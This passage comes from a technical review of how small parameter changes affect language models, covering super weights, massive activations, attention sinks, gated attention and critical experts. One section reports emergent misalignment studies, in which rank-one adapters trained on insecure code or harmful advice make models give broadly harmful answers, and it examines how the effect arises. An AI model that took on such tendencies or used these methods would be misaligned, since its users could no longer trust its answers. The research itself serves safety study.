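The random facts raised perplexity only from 37.25 to 37.5 and lowered PIQA accuracy from 78.5% to 78.0%. The other set, which edited the same matrix the same number of times, raised perplexity to 119 billion and lowered PIQA accuracy to 54.0%. ENCORE wrote 10,000 facts into several matrices of Llama 3 8B without a noticeable loss of performance, while one update with a faulty denominator ruined Llama 2 7B.

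## Training only a handful of parameters

In the most direct test so far, training only a few important weights made two models perform no better than chance, even though gradient training moves weights in small steps.

Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 selected weights of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, keeping the rest fixed. They trained on the 2,251 training questions of ARC-Easy, the four-choice science test, and measured accuracy on 2,376 other questions. As controls, they trained a low-rank update of the down-projection matrices in OLMo-1B and, separately, 4,096 weights chosen at random from the unselected positions in those matrices.

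| What they trained | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| 100 selected weights | 25.3% | 26.3% |
| 4,096 selected weights | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| 8,192 selected weights | about 25% | about 25% |
| 4,096 random weights | 64.18% | not tested |
| Low-rank update (1.31 million numbers) | 68.77% | not tested |

The failure also appeared on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Training 100 selected weights lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy from 61.6% to 53.2%, and training 1,000 lowered it to 50.7%. A rank-one update with 4,096 trained numbers lowered it only to 59.6%.

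Training the selected weights and their neighbours in the matrix did not help. Accuracy on ARC-Easy stayed between 25% and 26.3% with up to 36,864 trained weights. Subramanian and colleagues had hoped the neighbours would supply local context, but the order of rows and columns in these matrices is arbitrary. Reordering the intermediate values of a feed-forward block, along with the matching rows and columns, does not change its output. An entry diagonally next to a super weight is therefore no more closely related to it than almost any other entry in the matrix.

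### Which weights they trained

Subramanian and colleagues call the selected positions super weights, but they give two accounts of how they chose them, as they did for the weights they deleted. In describing their method, they say they ranked the weights of all the main matrices by size. In discussing limitations, they say they used the positions that Yu and colleagues had found from activation spikes.

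The counts support the first account. The pruning experiment used only two positions from Yu and colleagues' list for OLMo-1B. In a separate test, Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through the model and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. They found 58 positions in total, nine of which were recorded for every passage. Even the smallest training experiment used 100 positions, so it must have included many weights that were large but did not produce the largest spikes.

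How the large weights were selected also affects the comparison with the random weights. All the random weights are in down-projections, but only 52 of the model's 100 largest weights are. If the large weights were selected from all the matrices, the two groups differed in location as well as size, and changes to attention matrices could have contributed to the collapse.

The control's small gain over the untrained model is uncertain too, because it comes from one run. An ordinary LoRA update of the attention matrices scored 66.88% on OLMo-1B in one experiment but averaged 62.90% over ten random seeds in another. The standard deviation between seeds was only 0.45 points, so the two experiments probably differed in some unreported way. On OLMo-7B, the ten-seed average was 66.05%, well below the untrained model's 73.3%. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little, but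 this variation is too small to explain the gap of almost 40 points between random and selected weights.

### How far the weights moved

The training settings allow a rough check on how much the weights could change. Three passes through 2,251 questions in batches of 16 make about 420 steps. The optimizer was AdamW, a version of Adam. Because of Adam's rescaling, a weight whose gradient always has the same sign moves by about the learning rate at every step. At a constant rate of 0.0001, it can move by roughly

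420 × 0.0001 = 0.042.

The selected weights had an average size of 0.206, so the estimated change is about a fifth of a typical selected weight. The measured changes fit the estimate. They averaged 8.19%, or about 0.017, and the largest was 30.89%.

These changes are small compared with deletion, which changes a weight by 100%. Changing a super weight by 20% should also do little harm on its own, because normalization makes the exact size of a massive activation nearly irrelevant. Relative size cannot explain the contrast with random weights either. The selected weights were on average 58 times as large as their neighbours, which suggests that an ordinary weight is about 0.0035, and a change of 0.042 would be twelve times that.

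A more likely cause is the size of the inputs, as in the one-bit collapses of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B. If a weight multiplies an input of 200, changing the weight by 0.04 changes the output by 8. Gradient steps also move all the trained weights to lower the same loss, so their effects can add up, whereas random errors partly cancel. Changes to a few weights with very large inputs could then ruin the model even if most of the other changes were harmless.

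If so, a lower learning rate might prevent the collapse. Subramanian and colleagues report only one rate, and at least one of their runs was plainly unstable. When they trained 4,096 selected weights and their neighbours in OLMo-1B, the training loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

When only selected weights were trained, the training loss fell while perplexity on validation data exploded. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the weights memorized the training data. But 100 weights of 32 bits each can store at most 3,200 bits, less than the 4,500 or so needed for the answers to 2,251 four-choice questions. The loss can also fall without memorization, for example if the model learns the fixed layout of the questions.

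### Curvature and the optimizer

Subramanian and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why super weights are hard to train. Suppose that y_r is output r of a matrix W with input x, and L is the loss. Then

∂L/∂W_rj = (∂L/∂y_r) · x_j

∂²L/∂W_rj² = (∂²L/∂y_r²) · x_j².

If one input is M times as large as a typical one, the gradient for its weight is M times as large and the curvature (the second derivative) is M² times as large. An optimizer that divided the gradient by the curvature would change this weight by 1/M of the usual amount, so the output would change by as much as it does for an ordinary weight.

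Adam gives all weights steps of similar size instead of dividing by the curvature, so a step changes the output M times as much for the sensitive weight. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the steeper loss still limits how far the weight moves during training. Their measurements show little sign of this. With M = 50, reducing the movement by a factor of M would limit it to about 0.0008, or 0.4% of an average selected weight, but the measured change was 8.19%. Either the optimizer did not limit the movement of these weights, or most of them had ordinary inputs and did not need smaller steps.

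They also compare the 8.19% with an average change of 0.15% under LoRA. The two figures describe different weights, because LoRA changed only the attention matrices. The 0.15% is the average change in the entries of those matrices that have the same row and column numbers as the selected weights.

Direct measurements of curvature support the theory only weakly. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest inputs were on average 5 to 10 times the typical size in most layers, so under the theory, the curvature at the corresponding weights should have been 25 to 100 times that at random ones. The measured ratio had a median of 0.86 and a mean of 2.48, although it reached 74.5 for one pair. The pattern was similar for the loss after a tiny change to a weight, with a median ratio of 1.09 and a maximum of 72. Most of these weights were therefore about as sensitive as random ones, but a few were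 far more sensitive.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that training succeeds when an update coordinates changes across a whole layer. Their control contradicts this as a general rule, since training 4,096 scattered weights did no harm. The experiments show that one way of training a particular set of large weights fails. Finding the cause would require training the few confirmed super weights alone, training large weights that produce no spikes, and varying the learning rate.

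### Training only biases or gains

Training small groups of parameters often works well. *BitFit* (2021) trains only the biases of BERT and a new output layer for each task. The biases make up 0.09% of the parameters in BERT-base and 0.08% in BERT-large, but this gave results comparable to training the whole network. Training only the biases of the query matrices and of the first matrix in each feed-forward block was nearly as effective.

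BERT's biases include some of its most fragile parameters, among them 24 of the 48 outlier parameters in BERT-base. *Unfreeze with Care* (2022), a later paper that follows the method, trains the LayerNorm biases, among other parameters. Training a critical parameter therefore does not necessarily damage the network, at least when other parameters can adjust at the same time.

*Unfreeze with Care* also notes that training a random subset of BERT's parameters worked less well than training the biases. In OLMo-1B, by contrast, random weights did much better than the selected ones. Unlike other weights, a bias does not multiply an input, so a large activation cannot magnify the immediate effect of changing it.

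Training only biases has become less useful as models have grown. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), it performs significantly worse than full fine-tuning in models with more than a billion parameters, and the original LLaMA models have no biases to train. Choosing which biases to train is also difficult. *BEFT* (2025) notes that neither the size of a bias's change during training nor a score based on squared gradients is a reliable guide.

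Normalization gains can in principle do even more than biases, if there are enough of them. Suppose that A and B are fixed random matrices with m gains between them. Their combined effect is

A · diag(g) · B = g_1 a_1 b_1ᵀ + g_2 a_2 b_2ᵀ + … + g_m a_m b_mᵀ,

where a_i is column i of A and b_i is row i of B, written as a column. Each gain controls the strength of one fixed rank-one matrix. A target matrix of size d × d has d² entries, so reproducing an arbitrary one requires at least d² gains. With random A and B, d² gains are almost always enough.

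*The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) proves a related result for networks with several layers. Suitable normalization parameters can make a frozen network reproduce a target network exactly, but a width of d requires d² of them per layer. For a width of 4,096, that is 16.8 million parameters, whereas a normalization layer in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 gains. The proof constructs the required values but does not show that gradient training would find them, and it does not cover transformers.

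Biases can have a similar effect in a very wide network. If a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, a strongly negative bias switches it off for all inputs of limited size. Training only the biases can therefore keep the useful units of a random network and silence the rest. The same mechanism could disable a unit that the network needs, so changing the biases is not necessarily safe just because there are few of them.

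### Thirteen trained numbers

The most extreme case of successful training uses 13 numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with a method named TinyLoRA. It changes each matrix W to

W′ = W + U Σ (v_1 P_1 + … + v_u P_u) Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits W into channels that each connect one input direction to one output direction. The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and Σ holds the strength of each channel. TinyLoRA keeps only the two strongest channels. Each P_i is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers v_i.

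The model has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 matrices in total. Training one number per matrix therefore gives 196 trained parameters. Matrices can also share a number, and if they do so in groups of up to 16, the whole model needs only 13 trained parameters.

Each of the 13 trained numbers sets the strength of a fixed update in many matrices at once. The 196 matrices contain about 6.5 billion weights, or 86% of the model. In exact arithmetic, changing the 13 numbers can change nearly all of these weights, though rounding to 16 bits may leave many unchanged. Multiplying the 13 numbers by a large enough factor would wreck the model without changing the number of trained parameters.

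Reinforcement learning worked better than supervised training. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions, and training favoured those with the right final answer. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce given solutions, reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

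Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to fit every detail of a written solution, including many that have nothing to do with whether it is right. A reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about whether the attempt succeeded. They also suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and mainly has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

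The size of the improvement on GSM8K is uncertain. The paper's text gives the model's accuracy before this training as 76%, but a table gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for the three-billion-parameter version. If the higher figure is right, training 13 parameters raised accuracy by less than four points. The average over six mathematics tests is clearer evidence. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion were trained.

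The method worked better in larger models than in smaller ones, and better in Qwen models than in Llama models. With fewer than five trained parameters, the Llama models barely improved. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether the updates damaged other abilities.

Comparing these results with the OLMo experiments cannot isolate what makes small updates succeed, because Morris and colleagues used different models, trained them with reinforcement learning, and tried seven learning rates for each number of trained parameters. They tried several rates because the best one depends on the size of the update, which is another reason to doubt that failure at one learning rate rules out training super weights.

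Earlier research had also found that a small number of trained parameters can be enough if they affect the whole model. Subramanian and colleagues describe experiments with RoBERTa in which a fixed random matrix P spread d trained numbers over all N weights:

θ = θ_0 + P v.

Here θ_0 contains the original weights and v contains the trained numbers. Training about 200 numbers gave 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a paraphrase recognition test. Reaching the same level on MNLI, an inference test, took about 1,600.

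### Repairing a deleted super weight

Training a small part of a model can also undo damage. In a forum post, an independent researcher described deleting one super weight from the second layer's down-projection in OLMo-1B, which raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then trained a correction to the row that had contained the weight and kept the rest of the model fixed. The row has 8,192 entries, as many as the largest selection that Subramanian and colleagues trained.

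The training moved the damaged model's predictions closer to those of the original. After 400 steps on a laptop, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, still 45% above its original value. The damage had raised the average loss from 2.86 to 7.97, and the training lowered it to 3.23, reversing about 93% of the increase. The KL divergence from the original predictions fell from 5.03 to 0.37.

The correction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 to the original row and a length of 3.01, compared with 1.14 for the original, so it did not simply restore the missing weight. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the repair much worse. Many intermediate values feed the same output channel, so a different combination of them can probably rebuild much of the missing signal.

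Given the length of the repair, the OLMo collapse seems less likely to be a simple effect of moving weights too far. If 100 weights each change by 0.017, the combined change has a length of about 0.2, or one fifteenth of the length of the repair. The repair made its far larger change in the row that had contained a super weight, and the model improved. However, the repair started from a broken model and was trained to reproduce the original predictions across ordinary text, which would directly penalize broad damage. This was also only one experiment on one model, and it is unclear from the post whether the test passages were separate from the training text.

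### Harmful answers from rank-one updates

A small trained update can change a model's behaviour on many subjects while leaving its text readable. In one form of this, called emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice or code with hidden security flaws, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The usual test consists of eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning agreement with human values, and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

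Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-one adapter, a trained update added to one frozen matrix, can cause this. Such an adapter changes the matrix's output by

ΔW x = α (a · x) b.

Training adjusts the vectors a and b but leaves the multiplier α fixed. For every token, the adapter adds some multiple of the same vector b. On one down-projection of Qwen2.5-14B, the adapter has 18,944 trainable numbers but can change all 70.8 million entries of the matrix.

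*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding a suitable vector to a model's activations, without changing any weights, also produces broad misalignment. This fits the formula, since a rank-one adapter in a down-projection also adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream.

The relationship between the number of trained parameters and the strength of the effect is less clear. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks in all the main matrices. Adapters of every rank could change the same roughly 31 billion weights.

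| Rank | Trained numbers | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 million | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 67 million | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 268 million | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 537 million | 1.3% | 93% |

The rank-one update did the most damage by both measures, and about a fifth of that model's answers were incoherent. After full fine-tuning on the same examples, only 0.34% of answers were misaligned. Models trained at higher ranks answered with code more often, but this doesn't explain the trend, because the misaligned share also fell among coherent prose answers, from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64.

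Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-rank update has too little freedom to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a general harmful tendency the model already has. They compared the average activations for misaligned and aligned answers to find a direction for this tendency. The cosine similarity between this direction and the change in activations was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning.

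The trend does not hold generally. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, instead of insecure code, made about 22% of answers misaligned. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) tested ranks from 2 to 512 on a code-specialized version of that model, with three seeds per rank. Misalignment peaked at about 2% near rank 50, and two of the eight questions accounted for most of it. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* found that single-layer adapters usually had a stronger effect at rank 32 than at rank 4. Every adapter in those tests also made the model less coherent.

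Other training data can produce much higher rates, even in small models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-3B with three kinds of harmful advice. Between 26.8% and 34.5% of the answers to 168 unrelated prompts were misaligned, even though an answer had to score at least 70 for coherence to count. In a smaller test of nine prompts, 76 to 82% of all answers reached that score.

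Much of this behaviour depended on a few attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of five of each model's 576 heads with those of the original model. Misalignment on the nine prompts fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the model trained on medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial advice and from 41.7% to 11.1% for extreme sports advice. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The answers did not become less coherent, so these heads influenced the harmful behaviour more than the models' general ability to write.

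Rank-one adapters also affect what a model predicts the user will write. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless and a harmful task. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigned a probability of about 83% to the outcome that led to the harmless task. Rank-one adapters trained on harmful sports or financial advice removed about half of this bias, and rank-32 adapters removed far more. The two kinds of adapter also differed in which matrices they changed and how strongly they scaled the update, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

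Details of the training data can affect how permanent the damage appears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned by training a single rank-one adapter on risky financial advice. Further training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, which stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, renewed training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

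## How architecture and training affect fragility

Massive activations make many models fragile, but several groups have trained language models that have far smaller activation spikes and predict text about as well as standard models. Few experiments have tested whether these models also lack critical weights.

Developers have a practical reason to want smaller spikes. Owen and colleagues note that the massive activations in Gemma 3 can make calculations in the FP16 number format unstable during both inference and fine-tuning.

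### Changing the normalization

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Pre-norm plus output normalization | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
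| Output normalization, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |

The second design normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream:

h' = h + norm(F(norm(h))).

With 4,096 channels, no normalized value can exceed 64 before the gain multiplies it, so a single block would need a gain of about 60 to produce a spike of 3,818. A standard block has no such limit.

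The query-key variant also removes the input normalization from everything except queries and keys. Because its spikes are tiny, Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that large activations serve mainly to influence queries and keys. Another possible reason for the tiny spikes is that the value vectors now come from the unnormalized stream. A spike in the thousands would enter them at full size, which could lead training to suppress it.

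DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that treats each channel separately:

y_j = γ_j · tanh(α x_j) + β_j.

tanh(αx) maps every input x to a value between −1 and 1. If α is 0.5, an input of 2 becomes 0.76 and an input of 2,000 becomes 1. The large input has no effect on the other channels, whereas under RMSNorm a spike of 2,000 could shrink them about 31-fold, so a spike loses its main function. The model still had attention sinks, so something else must have made the first token's key stand out.

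DynamicTanh did much worse in another study, by Qiu, Huang and colleagues, who trained two-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. The loss was 1.964 with standard normalization. With DynamicTanh, training diverged at a learning rate of 0.001, and at 0.0005 the loss was 2.216, making perplexity about 29% higher than with standard normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a lower base rate of 0.0003, which may have suited DynamicTanh better, but the two studies also differed in model size and data. Output normalization is the safer example of a change that shrinks spikes without lowering quality.

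### Training settings and feed-forward design

The size of the spikes also depends on ordinary training settings. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 and perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.4. The amplifier in the early feed-forward block can explain the larger spike. In the amplifier's simplest form, the spike is proportional to the product of a down-projection weight and the lengths of a gate row and an up row, so making all three about 48% larger makes the spike 3.2 times as large. Weight decay shrinks these weights, while the loss barely limits their growth because normalization makes the spike's exact size almost irrelevant.

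Larger spikes don't indicate a better or worse model. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion halved the largest activation to 1,848 and improved perplexity to 9.5. Reducing the learning rate to a quarter also shrank the spike, to 1,447, but perplexity worsened to 11.8.

The height of a spike is a poor measure of how much a model relies on attention sinks, because spikes can grow while sinks become rare. In one run, the training loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096 of each text, so the model was never trained to predict from a short context. The largest activation reached 38,470 and the sink ratio fell to 13.0%, but perplexity stayed at 10.1. The researchers infer that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for a prediction.

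The type of feed-forward block affects how suddenly the spikes appear. An older design without a gate matrix produced a spike of 3,369 at the same perplexity as the standard block. Replacing each block with a single linear layer reduced the spike to 688 but raised perplexity to 12.5. Replacing all the feed-forward blocks with attention blocks reduced the spike to 637 but raised perplexity to 10.8. Both of these replacements built up large values gradually, over several layers. Gradual growth could make each weight less important, as in Falcon 2 11B, where zeroing the massive activations did little harm.

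### Giving each head its own default

A standard attention head attends to the sink by default when no earlier token is relevant. A head with a built-in alternative doesn't need a sink or the massive activations that support it.

Sun, Chen and colleagues added a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ to every head. These belong to no token, but the head treats them as one more position:

output = p_1 v_1 + … + p_n v_n + p′ v′.

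The softmax now covers n + 1 scores, and p′ is the share that goes to the learned position. The researchers trained three small GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with an extra sink token at the start of its input, and one with the learned keys and values. All three performed equally well, but only the third had no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer. The researchers lacked the computing power to repeat this with larger models.

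OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a simpler version, in which each head learns a single number b, called a sink logit. If the scores are s_1 to s_n, token i receives the attention

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^b + e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)).

The share of attention that goes to the sink logit adds nothing to the output. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that this share is 34% to 48% in gpt-oss-20b. In both versions, its size depends on how well the actual tokens in the context match the query.

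Gated attention lets a head reduce its output directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the heads' output Y by a gate computed from the block's normalized input X:

Y′ = Y * σ(X W_θ).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and W_θ is a learned matrix. A gate near zero switches the head off for the current token, so the head no longer needs a sink. The researchers compared several gates in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

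| Gate | Perplexity | Largest activation | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 1,053 | 46.7% |
| One per output channel of each head | 5.761 | 94 | 4.8% |
| One per head | 5.792 | 98 | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 5.801 | 286 | 30.1% |
| Applied to the values | 5.820 | 125 | 29.7% |
| Learned but the same for every input | 5.917 | 471 | 36.4% |

The gates with one number per head added only 1.6 million parameters. Adding 400 million parameters as extra experts lowered perplexity only to 5.964, so the gates' improvement doesn't come from making the model larger. Gating the values almost eliminated the spikes, but much of the sink remained, which is further evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations.

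Sun, Canziani and colleagues reproduced the effect of gating on activation spikes in their seven-billion-parameter model. Giving each channel its own gate reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 202 and the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5%, while perplexity went from 10.1 to 10.0. With gates that ignored the input, the largest activation was still 1,922. A head evidently needs to adjust how much it contributes for each token.

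Gating doesn't seem to remove useful information along with the spikes. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict the next token from each layer's activations and found comparable information in models with and without gates.

The effect may not appear in very small models. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce it at about one million parameters. They also removed almost all of the attention sink by changing the training objective while keeping the architecture the same, so architecture alone does not determine a model's sinks.

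Suppressing spikes does much more harm when the model has no alternative to them. Qiu, Huang and colleagues capped the values in the residual stream throughout training. The standard model diverged with a cap of 10 or 100, and its loss rose from 1.964 to 1.970 with a cap of 1,000. A model with gated attention trained successfully even with a cap of 10, and its loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960.

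### Designs in current open models

Several recent open-weight models use one of these alternatives. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found no massive activations in gpt-oss, which has sink logits, and a peak activation of only 38.5 in Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention. By contrast, the first token's activations exceed 1,000 in two channels of Qwen3-235B, and DeepSeek-V3 also has massive activations.

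Other models replace most of their softmax attention with linear attention, which summarizes earlier tokens in a running state of fixed size and has no attention shares that must add up to one. In the two-billion-parameter experiments, using only linear attention reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 510. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B uses linear attention in 24 of its 32 layers. Qwen3.8-27B also mixes the two types, while Gemma 4 26B uses only softmax attention.

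Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, combines several of these changes. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention and the other 24 use gated attention. It also replaces the residual stream's running total with a mechanism that controls how much each layer reads from earlier ones, so a spike would no longer automatically reach every later layer. The model's developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of its spikes or sinks.

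### Critical experts

Mixture-of-experts models can concentrate the same dependence in a few experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* shows that the router, which assigns tokens to experts, gives particular experts exceptionally high scores for the first token and sends it to them, and that these experts create the massive activations. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts in consecutive early layers build up the massive activations in steps. Removing all three experts eliminates these activations and reduces attention to the first token by about 90% or more in most layers.

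Su, Li and colleagues found such experts by looking for extreme values in the down-projection outputs of the layers where massive activations form. They then made the model skip these experts whenever the router selected them. The mean accuracy in the table is an average over nine tests, including GSM8K.

| Model | Experts removed | Perplexity | Mean accuracy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2% → 55.0% | 89.6% → 42.4% |
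| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3% → 43.9% | 37.8% → 9.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8% → 49.4% | 57.3% → 24.3% |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen experts, even from the same layers, changed mean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The critical experts were the same before and after the developers' later training.

The damage was greatest in long reasoning. Removing ten of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1 raised perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, but mean accuracy on five tests of reasoning and programming fell from 75.6% to 1.8%. On the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, it fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. In nearly every answer, the damaged model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. A model can fail completely in use after only a modest rise in perplexity because perplexity is measured on text written by people, whereas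 in a long answer the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

The critical expert that Su, Li and colleagues identify in Mixtral, expert 3 in layer 1, is probably the one that Oh and colleagues damaged by zeroing 50 rows. Oh and colleagues number theirs as expert 4 in layer 2, which would match if they count from one and Su, Li and colleagues count from zero.

### Reducing dependence in existing models

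Fine-tuning can make an existing model less dependent on its critical weights. Oh and colleagues developed a method for this called MacDrop. At each training step, it sets a random share of the entries in the five critical rows of the gate and up matrices to zero, then restores them. The share starts at 80% and gradually falls to zero. During this process, a small trainable update learns to work with a model whose massive activations are unreliable.

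The researchers fine-tuned two models for 579 steps with either LoRA or DoRA, a related method that adjusts the size and direction of weights separately. They then deleted the three most critical rows of each matrix and measured mean accuracy on five tests, on which guessing would average about 40%.

| Model | Update | Ordinary fine-tuning | With MacDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | LoRA | 40.4% | 47.7% |
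| Llama 3 8B | DoRA | 40.3% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | LoRA | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B | DoRA | 56.4% | 73.3% |

Without the deletion, the Llama model with DoRA scored 76.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 76.4% with MacDrop. The method therefore makes the model much more robust without reducing its accuracy, at least with DoRA. However, the trained update may now produce the missing signal itself. In that case, the update could contain new critical weights, which the researchers did not look for. They also did not report perplexity after the deletion.

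Masking channels in the first token's input, as Shi and colleagues did, is another possible remedy. In their fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking the 10% of channels with the largest gains raised mean accuracy on five tests from 64.43% to 64.91% without further training. Fine-tuning the model with the mask in place gave 64.92%. These gains are small, and they did not test whether the masked model tolerates deleted weights better.

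Masking every channel without retraining reduced mean accuracy to 37.89%, but a model fine-tuned with the full mask reached 62.24%. If the projections have no biases, an input of zeros gives the first token a key and a value of zero. Its attention score is then zero for every query, so it adds e^0 = 1 to the softmax denominator and nothing to the output, which is equivalent to a sink logit fixed at zero. The model can thus learn to use a constant in place of the massive activation, much as BERT recovered on its tasks when researchers removed its outlier parameters before fine-tuning.

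A version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned for mathematics, however, did not collapse even without retraining. The full mask lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 only from 43.0% to 38.3% and left its accuracy on GSM8K almost unchanged.

### Small spikes and critical weights

A model with small spikes can still have critical weights, because another stored number can take over a spike's function. Qiu, Huang and colleagues multiplied each channel by a learned number just before normalization. In a model with gated attention, this reduced the largest activation in the residual stream from 2,800 to 640 and slightly improved the loss, from 1.957 to 1.954. The learned numbers now enlarged the channels that set the normalization divisor. If such a number turns a value of 10 into 2,000, setting that number to zero would remove the large value, as deleting a super weight does, but only for one block's input.

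Output normalization has a similar weak point. One gain scales everything a block writes to a channel, so zeroing the gain in an early block could remove a signal that all later blocks use. Sink logits should be safer, because each head has its own. If a head has 100 scores of −5 and a sink logit of 1, setting the logit to zero would raise the attention to actual tokens from 20% to 40% and double the size of the head's output, but it would not directly change any other head.

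The newer designs also keep channels whose activations are large for nearly every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found such channels in both gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next. Changing the weights that write to these channels could affect the normalization of every token.

Only deletion tests can show whether any of these weights are critical, and no one seems to have published such tests on models with gated attention or sink logits. All five models that collapsed when Subramanian and colleagues deleted super weights have conventional attention. The closest evidence comes from Gemma 2, which normalizes the output of each block and tolerated the deletions by Oh and colleagues. But they deleted weights in only one layer, and zeroing the massive activations of Gemma 2 2B clearly harmed it.

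The bit-flip experiments by Rubey and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that newer designs remain vulnerable to changes in single weights. Qwen3.8-27B occasionally failed in those tests, and it uses mostly linear attention if it follows the same pattern as Qwen3.5-9B. But flipping bits can enlarge a weight, so these failures don't show that deleting a weight would also make the model fail.

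A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they use gating, search both for critical weights, and delete the candidates one at a time and in groups. The search would have to include gains, sink logits and gate weights, because a search based only on activation spikes could miss them.

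## Why the number of changed parameters predicts damage poorly

The number of changed parameters leaves out how far each one moves, how large an input it multiplies and how the rest of the network responds to the result. The count also depends on the coordinates used for the residual stream, which one can change without changing any of the model's predictions.

### A weight's immediate effect

If an update adds a matrix Δ to a weight matrix, the output for an input x changes by Δx. Each changed weight contributes its change times the activation it multiplies.

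Suppose that one weight changes by 1 and multiplies an activation of 1,000. The output shifts by 1,000. Now suppose that 4,096 weights feeding one output each change by 0.001, with random signs, and that their inputs all have a size of 1. The contributions partly cancel, so the output typically shifts by only

0.001 × √4,096 = 0.064.

Changing 4,096 weights then has about one 16,000th of the effect of changing one. Adding up the absolute changes also ranks the two edits in the wrong order, since the 4,096 small changes sum to 4.1, more than the single large change. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, ranks them correctly. But it ignores the inputs, so it gives a ratio of 16 instead of 16,000.

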